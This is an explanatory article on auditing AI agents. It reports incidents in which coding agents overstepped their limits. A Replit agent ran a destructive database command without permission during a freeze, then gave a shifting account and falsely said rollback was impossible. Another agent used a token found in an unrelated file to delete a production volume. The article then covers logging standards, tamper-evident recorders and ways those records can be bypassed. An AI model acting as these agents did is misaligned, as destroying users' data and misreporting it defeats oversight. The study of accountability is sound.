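The agent's account of the deletion changed. In messages quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent first wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. It later wrote that it had run the command `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked". It also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted on July 19 that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

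| Record | Holder | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Replit, in the chat history | Lemkin's description of the freeze |
| Disclosure | Nobody, apparently | No sign that the agent showed Lemkin the command first |
| Approval | Nobody | Lemkin had not given permission |
| Action | Presumably Replit | The command's name, from the agent's own message |
| Effect | Replit | Its chief executive's confirmation of the deletion, and the successful rollback |

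The agent's messages could not replace an effect record, because the first message left out the cause and the agent's claim about recovery was false. Replit spokesperson Patrick Purvis told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim. SaaStr believes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack pointed out that this documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin could have tested the agent's claim by reading the documentation or trying the rollback. SaaStr reports that the false claim nearly prevented the recovery.

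The agent's confession is also weak evidence. Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin asking whether it had "deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze". The question already stated everything the agent confessed to, and a model that tends to agree with its user might have said yes even if something else had emptied the database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025). His confirmation is much better evidence, because Replit ran the system and had a strong reason to deny the deletion if its records allowed it.

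`npm run db:push` runs whatever script the project has stored under the name `db:push`, so a search of the action log for words like "delete" would miss it. To link the command to the missing rows, an auditor would need the script and the database's own log.

The public accounts also differ on what Lemkin had told the agent. SaaStr connects eleven warnings in capital letters to code changes during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about them just after describing another problem, a database of 4,000 fictional people that the agent had created. The full chat history would show what each warning forbade and whether it came before the deletion.

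Restoring the data can destroy that history. According to the documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback discards later changes to the project, including the "AI conversation context". If it worked that way here, the rollback would have removed part of the task record. Lemkin's screenshots were safe because he had posted them on X. It is safer to export the chat and the logs before rolling back.

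Masad announced separate development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the agent lacks permission to change the live data, so protecting that data no longer depends on the agent obeying an instruction in the chat. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can enforce a real code freeze.

### PocketOS: a token for web domains that could delete a database

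PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. When it ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, with one request to Railway, deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

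Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway's interface handled the request like any other authenticated command, such as one from an automated deployment.

Crane and Abdelwahab both published the request. It contains the token, the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID, but no task number, approval number or agent name. If several people and agents had shared the token, Railway could not have told from these fields which of them sent the request or for what job. A proposed Internet standard is meant to make such calls traceable to a person's task.

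| Record | Holder | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | PocketOS, and probably Cursor | Crane's summary: a routine job in staging |
| Disclosure | Nobody | Railway's interface asked for no confirmation |
| Approval | Nobody | Crane had not asked for any deletion |
| Action | Railway, and probably Cursor | The request, with the token removed and the volume's ID shortened |
| Effect | Railway | The deleted volume, and backups that seemed to have gone with it |

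The effect record was misleading too. Railway warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane believed the newest usable copy was three months old. But according to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the company recovered the data, apparently in full. A dashboard is one view of a system's records, so an auditor who finds something missing there should ask the provider to check its storage.

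Until then, PocketOS had to work from the old copy. Rental customers were arriving on Saturday to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from email confirmations, calendars and payment histories at Stripe, a payment company. Stripe was also still billing some recent PocketOS customers who were missing from the restored database. Crane estimated that these mismatches would take weeks to sort out. The later recovery probably removed most of that work, though the bookings made over the weekend may still have needed merging.

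Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion and published the request the next day. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether the data could be recovered. The data was recovered on Sunday, and both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, later said the recovery took 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. The 30 minutes are compatible with the wait of more than 30 hours because Cooper counted from when he and Crane connected. Railway published its explanation on Tuesday, four days after the deletion.

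### The second confession

Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

The reply is weaker evidence than the request, since Crane and Railway were in dispute and still published the same request. The one system rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive commands in git, a tool that manages versions of code. Read literally, that rule doesn't cover deleting a disk at a cloud provider. An auditor would have to read the system instructions to find out whether another rule did. The reply's explanation about guessing fits the known facts, but no other published record confirms it.

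Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that every one was "effectively root", meaning it had full control, but Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover a single workspace, project or environment. A token limited to staging should have kept the agent away from the production volume, so Railway's account is stronger on this point. However, none of the ordinary tokens listed is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, and Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

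They also blamed different parties. Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its own safety rules and Railway for accepting such a request without confirmation. Railway did acknowledge that customers who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay there too.

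Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had given a public account when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Information about the steps between the credential problem and the request therefore comes from Crane, who relied partly on the agent's own account. If Cursor kept a log of the session, it could show which files the agent opened, what the agent was looking for and whether anything in its context identified the volume as production.

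### A cleanup that somebody wanted

In both of those cases the user hadn't asked for a deletion. Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website, and part of the job was to clean up duplicates. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't correctly distinguish the live parts from those that were safe to delete, according to Fortune (2026). The agent then erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data.

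In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev attributes the loss to a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources according to configuration files. Support staff at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, helped him recover the data.

A loose join would have succeeded here, because a log entry reading "removed duplicates" would have matched the task of removing duplicates. To catch the mistake, somebody would have had to compare the resource IDs in the deletion plan with AWS's list of live resources. An approval that named those IDs would have given Grigorev and an auditor something to check. Grigorev later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent by letting it both make and execute the changes.

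Avinash Rajeev, who leads a technology risk team at the consultancy PwC, told IT Brew that agents should leave critical steps such as database updates to an ordinary script. The script can log who ran it, when, on which object and what changed, and save an "undo file" with the original state. The log and undo file would give an auditor an action record and part of an effect record. The script wouldn't have helped Grigorev if it had relied on the same wrong information about what was live, unless the undo file included a copy of the data.

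### When one company holds all the records

Crane and Railway each had part of the evidence, so outsiders could compare their accounts. In a dispute over an AWS outage in December 2025, Amazon held nearly all the evidence.

The Financial Times reported that a system used by AWS customers was interrupted for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to The Standard's summary, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon called the report inaccurate. It said a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) had briefly interrupted one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon called this user error, "not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual change.

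Both explanations could be right about the mechanism, because the role could have allowed a deletion that Kiro then chose to make. The log of calls and the role's settings would show whether that happened. They wouldn't settle whether to call it an AI error, which depends on how much an engineer should have to anticipate. AWS wrote an internal report but never published it, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Outsiders therefore can't check either side's version.

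A company's customers may not know that a record is missing. *Incident 1218* in the AI Incident Database describes a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed some file access to leave no audit entry. Microsoft fixed the fault in August 2025, reportedly without notifying customers.

### Nine cases, or 188

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. The security company Adversa AI counted nine public cases from June 2025 to July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The totals measure different things, and both companies benefit from concern about the problem. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the jobs that agents completed safely. Controlled tests of approvals can count both successes and failures, but only for the chosen tasks.

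Publicity also affects which cases become known. According to an O'Reilly article, this incident is known because Crane wrote about it, and his post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Companies that quietly restore a backup have little reason to publicize what happened.

Details also change in the retelling. The O'Reilly article describes the agent's job as routine database maintenance, while Crane described a staging task that ran into a credential problem. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's code editor, but the two are separate vendors. A reader who relied on that description would look for the agent's log at the wrong company.

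The best-known cases also involve obvious damage. Lemkin and Crane discovered that their databases were gone without joining any records. If an agent had changed the prices of forty rental bookings without permission, PocketOS might not have noticed for months, and there would have been no viral post about it. Comparing effects with approvals is most useful for finding these less obvious changes, which are probably underrepresented in public incident reports.

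## A proposed Internet standard for auditing agents across organizations

European law will require some organizations to keep AI logs even if nobody has noticed a problem. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The first date was originally August 2, 2026, but according to National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed it. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, cites late technical standards as one reason.

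A company that provides a high-risk system must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for organizations that use such a system.

These rules require organizations to record and keep logs, but not to join them. Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but doesn't prescribe a shared identifier or a comparison with anyone else's records. A regulator could still argue that logs like the lender's, which lacked the case number, don't provide enough traceability. The article comes closest to requiring an approval record in its extra rules for remote biometric identification, where the logs must identify the people who verified the results.

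An agent that buys monitors probably isn't high-risk, and the supplier's order book isn't an AI log, so these duties would cover neither of the two records being joined. Six months may also be too short a retention period, because if a dispute starts in the eighth month, one company may have deleted its log while the other still has its own.

### Three agents and one ticket

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a way for organizations to join their records. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the Internet's technical standards. No IETF group has adopted the proposal. The version of September 7, 2026 expires in March 2027 and leaves the exact record formats to later documents.

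In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake, so it isn't clear whom to ask for a refund. With some invented details, the messages might look like this:

| Step | Message or result |
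| --- | --- |
| User to own agent | "Find me a cheap flight to Oslo on Friday" |
| User's agent to agency's agent | "Economy, at most $300" |
| Agency's agent to airline's agent | "Earliest departure, any class" |
| Airline's booking system | Business class, $1,140, non-cancellable |

The agency's agent dropped the limit. An auditor with only the request and the ticket could not tell which of the three agents was at fault.

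The draft defines four types of record:

- An *interaction record* contains prompts, replies, instructions, approvals and refusals, including messages between agents. It can hold the task record and much of the approval record.
- An *action record* describes an event at the boundary where it took effect, such as the airline issuing the ticket. Despite its name, it is closer to an effect record than to the harness's log of a call.
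- A *delegation record* names who passed authority to whom, for what, and with which constraints.
- An *authorization transition record* gives an agent's permissions before and after a change, what triggered the change and who was responsible. An auditor can read these records in order to work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

The delegation record might not be enough to find the fault in the flight example. The draft's sample record contains a general permission, `email.send`, and an expiry time. A permission such as `ticket.buy` would look the same for economy and business class. The auditor would need the interaction records of the messages between the agents, or a delegation record with a price limit. The draft also doesn't mention storing what an approver's screen showed, so an organization that needs a disclosure record would have to add one.

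### The shared audit context

Every record contains a trace ID for the whole job and a parent ID that points to an earlier event. It also names the party that acted and, where relevant, the person or organization it acted for. Agents pass this *audit context* with their requests, in web headers or inside an access token. The audit context could build on W3C Trace Context, which has no fields for identity, delegation or permissions.

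The draft's sample records show how an auditor could use a shared trace ID. Three of them have the same one, `trace-abc`:

| Time | Record | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | Action | `agent-42` creates a calendar event with the permission `calendar.write` |
| 10:01 | Delegation | `agent-42` gives another agent permission to send email |
| 10:02 | Authorization transition | The user approves adding `calendar.write` to `calendar.read` |

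Each record looks fine on its own, but together they show an agent that wrote to a calendar two minutes before the user allowed it and passed on an email permission it doesn't appear to have had. Kühlewind and Birkholz probably meant the samples as separate illustrations, but an auditor who got these records from a live system should ask about both discrepancies.

This design relies on every participant to pass on the identifiers that link the records, whereas the Consolidated Audit Trail has a central body that links them. If the agency's agent drops the trace ID, the airline's records start a separate trail, and nobody has the job of finding and repairing the break. The design is meant for investigations after the event. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave its use for blocking actions out of scope, so it would not stop the purchase of the business-class ticket.

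The records can go to an independent audit store, or each agent can keep its own store and send copies to the agent it is dealing with. If the airline's agent sent copies to the agency's agent, the agency would still have them after the airline deleted the originals. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that this second option requires more trust in the companies that run the agents than an independent store would.

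### Why the service writes its own record

Kühlewind and Birkholz assume that nobody should have to trust the agent, so they want the service that carries out a request to record that request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports. If the agency's agent asked for any class but claimed to have asked for economy, the airline could produce a record of the actual request.

In the flight example, however, the airline runs both its agent and its booking system, so the booking system's record is independent of the user's and the agency's agents but not of the airline's own. The ticket in the user's inbox and the charge on the user's card would be useful outside evidence.

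The draft is also unclear about who writes the action record. In one passage, the agent writes it and the service writes a separate "service record". Another places the action record at the boundary where the action took effect. An auditor needs to know which applies, because an action record written by the agent has the same weakness as the harness's log.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

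A *delegation chain* lists who passed authority to whom, from the user to the last agent or service. The draft builds it on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user by presenting an access token instead of the user's password. The token specifies what the program may do.

In OAuth's *token exchange*, an agent trades the token it received for a new one that it can use with the next service. For the flight, this could work as follows:

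1. The user signs in, and the user's agent gets a token that names the user as its subject and the agent as the current actor.
2. The agency's agent presents that token to an authorization server, along with proof of its own identity. The server issues a new token with the same subject. A field called `act` names the agency's agent, with the user's agent nested inside it.
3. The airline's agent does the same, ideally for a token with narrower permissions. The booking system receives a token that names the user and all three agents.

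The authorization server signs each token, so a later agent can't remove an earlier one from the chain without invalidating the signature. Tracing baggage doesn't have this protection. The companies must still accept one another's authorization servers, and the draft relies on other unfinished proposals for that.

The airline's action record might look like this, with invented values and the draft's provisional field names:

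```json
{
  "event_id": "act-31",
  "trace_id": "trip-9f2",
  "parent_id": "int-12",
  "actor": {"type": "agent", "id": "airline-agent"},
  "on_behalf_of": {"type": "user", "id": "traveler-5"},
  "action": {"target": "airline.bookings", "operation": "issue_ticket"},
  "delegation_chain": ["traveler-5", "user-agent", "agency-agent", "airline-agent"]
}
```

An auditor can follow `int-12` back to the message in which the agency's agent asked for any class, but the record doesn't include the fare class or the price. The draft's sample action record also has no field for a call's arguments or result, so an auditor would have to get those details elsewhere.

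The `delegation_chain` field is a plain list that duplicates the signed chain in the token. The two could disagree, and the draft leaves the rules for reconciling them to a later document. The draft's text also makes a human user the subject of every token for the job, but its sample token names the agent as the subject. If some companies followed the text and others followed the sample, an auditor who searched tokens for a user's ID would miss some of that user's jobs.

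### A valid credential with no task behind it

The request that deleted PocketOS's database had a valid token but no link to a task that a person had authorized. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, within the limits of what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found that few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

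The proposed design might have helped PocketOS in two ways. A token with an audit context would have identified the job, so an auditor could have compared a routine task in staging with the deletion of a production disk. The agent's identity credential would also have been short-lived and usable only with a secret key that the agent's software keeps. A long-lived token that works for anyone who finds it in a file doesn't fit this design, but Railway would have had to stop accepting such tokens for this to help.

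A trail can also contain a delegation that never took effect. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes three faults in one company's AI platform, none of which involved an attacker:

- When a user entered a shared workspace, the software should have limited the user's session to that workspace. This step failed, but the interface reported success, and the audit record showed a delegation that didn't exist.
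- When a gateway couldn't tie a session to a workspace, it fell back to a general login. The user's identity was correct, but later requests reached resources outside the workspace.
- A container, a package holding a program and what it needs to run, could present valid credentials even if someone had built it from unverified software.

The platform's engineers fixed the first two faults by refusing the request if the session couldn't be tied to the workspace. The three faults show that a delegation record can be false even if nobody tampered with it, although faults on one platform don't show how common the problem is. To detect the false delegation, an auditor would have to compare the record with the permissions the service actually received.

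Even a chain with no false entries may not show that the result was permitted. Two agents could each read a file they were allowed to read, and a third could combine the contents into something the user had no right to see. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, though an audit trail could at least list the files used to produce the result.

### Which software wrote the record, and when

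*Attestation* is a way to check which software produced a record. In remote attestation, the computer measures the software it is running, typically by hashing it, and signs the result. A separate verifier compares the signed result with known good values and issues a statement, which the record can include or refer to. That check could have exposed the unverified container on Tallam's platform.

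An attested record can still be wrong, because the approved software may have a bug. An unmodified copy of the CrewAI version that lost approved actions would pass attestation if that version was on the verifier's list. The draft also uses "attestation" for weaker evidence, such as an agent's signature on its own record, so an auditor needs to check which kind of attestation a record has.

A *transparency log*, a list that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, helps establish whether a record existed at a given time. When the airline registers a record, the log returns a signed receipt. If the airline later changes "any class" to "business class" in the stored request, the altered version no longer matches the receipt. But a false record can also get a receipt, so registration helps most when it happens before anyone has a reason to lie. Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to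 register consequential records before they leave the systems that produced them, or as soon as the network allows.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

The draft includes no measurements. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a prototype with similar protections. Each event has eight parts, including the action the model proposed, the approval and the prompt shown to the approver, the call as sent, and its result. An event can therefore combine disclosure, approval, action and some evidence of the effect without a join key. But one program writes all eight parts, so they aren't independent evidence for one another. The paper uses "intent" to mean the tool and arguments the model chose, so the eight parts don't include the user's original request.

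The recorder protects the events in three steps:

1. Each event includes the hash of the one before it.
2. After every 100 events, the recorder hashes the events' hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*, and the last value is its root. An auditor can check one event against the root with about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events.
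3. The recorder combines the root with the value from the previous batch and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

The published value for batch *t* is

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

where M_t is the batch's root, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If somebody removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

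In tests on simulated agent work, recording an event took a median of about 48 millionths of a second. Each event took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. At the assumed fees, publishing the values for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent produces one event a second, an intruder has up to 100 seconds to alter events before the recorder publishes their batch of 100. Publishing after every 10 events would cut this to 10 seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23.

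The researchers also tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions:

| Change | Hash chain detected | Chain and Merkle tree detected | With published values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a rival version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later event contained its hash. A rival log is internally consistent, so an auditor can detect it only by comparing it with an outside record, such as the published values. An intruder who controls the machine could presumably recompute both the chain and the tree, which is another reason to keep a copy of those values elsewhere.

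Separate fields also made the log easier to search. A text search of the plain log for a particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured field returned just the correct one. The researchers had planted the incident and written the queries themselves, so an investigator with an unfamiliar incident would probably do less well.

### Actions that never reach the recorder

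The Agent Flight Recorder explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The hash chain, the Merkle tree and the published values all still verify if the airline's agent makes a call that bypasses the recorder, as the signed log did in Zhao's email example. The event numbers don't reveal the missing call either, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on attested hardware, so that a verifier could check that it was running an unmodified version that records every call. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but the agent would also need to have no other route to the service. An auditor can test for bypassing more directly with the service records in the Kühlewind and Birkholz design, by comparing the booking system's list of requests with the agent's log.

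That test fails if the service doesn't keep a record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design can't deal with a hostile service that refuses to record what happened. It also can't deal with collusion among the operators of all the roles, or with a model whose aims differ from its user's. Collusion may require fewer organizations than there are roles, because the draft lets one organization play several. If a travel group owned the agency, the airline and the audit store, it could coordinate their records. Registering the records with several outside transparency logs would stop the group from changing them later, but not from agreeing on a false version beforehand.

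### What a shared identifier reveals

The trace ID that lets an auditor follow a job also lets other companies follow it. If the airline, a hotel and a clinic all receive `trip-9f2`, any two of them can compare records and learn that they are serving the same trip. The delegation chain reveals who took part earlier, and the parent IDs reveal how the work was divided up. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several remedies, each of which gives the auditor more to do:

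| Remedy | What it hides | What the auditor then needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Register only the hash of a conversation | The text | The original, from whoever kept it |
| Encrypt the shared ID for a particular auditor | The ID, from services that don't need it | The decryption key |
| Give each service a different ID | That two services worked on the same job | A list that matches the IDs |
| Replace the chain with a code when it leaves the company | The names of earlier users and agents | The company's table of codes |

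If each service has a different ID for the same user, whoever keeps the table matching those IDs controls whether the records can be joined. If a company deleted its table after six months, the airline would have a genuine record that nobody could trace to a user. It therefore makes sense to keep the table at least as long as the records that depend on it.

A hash of a value as short as the fare class also needs added random data, as in AP2's signed checkouts, so that nobody can guess the value. Even with it, the log's receipt shows that an interaction took place and when.

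### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a competing Internet-Draft that is also an individual proposal, focuses on the log of a single agent. It specifies one hash chain per session and requires hashes in place of raw inputs and outputs. For high-risk systems, the authorization must be logged before any action that changes an outside system, and the outcome must be logged afterwards. An auditor could therefore spot approved work that a harness lost, because the authorization would have no matching outcome. Sharif also asks agents to declare whether they write their own logs, and recommends an independent recorder for agents with a verified identity. The draft is more specific than Kühlewind and Birkholz's but less helpful for the flight, because the three companies would have separate chains and would not be required to share a trace ID. Its legal summary is out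 of date because it still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duty.

The two proposals could work together if each company kept its own log in Sharif's format and added the shared trace ID as an extra field, which the format allows. Under the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own trail. The airline could still leave the fare class out of its entries, and an auditor would then have to ask the user for the ticket.
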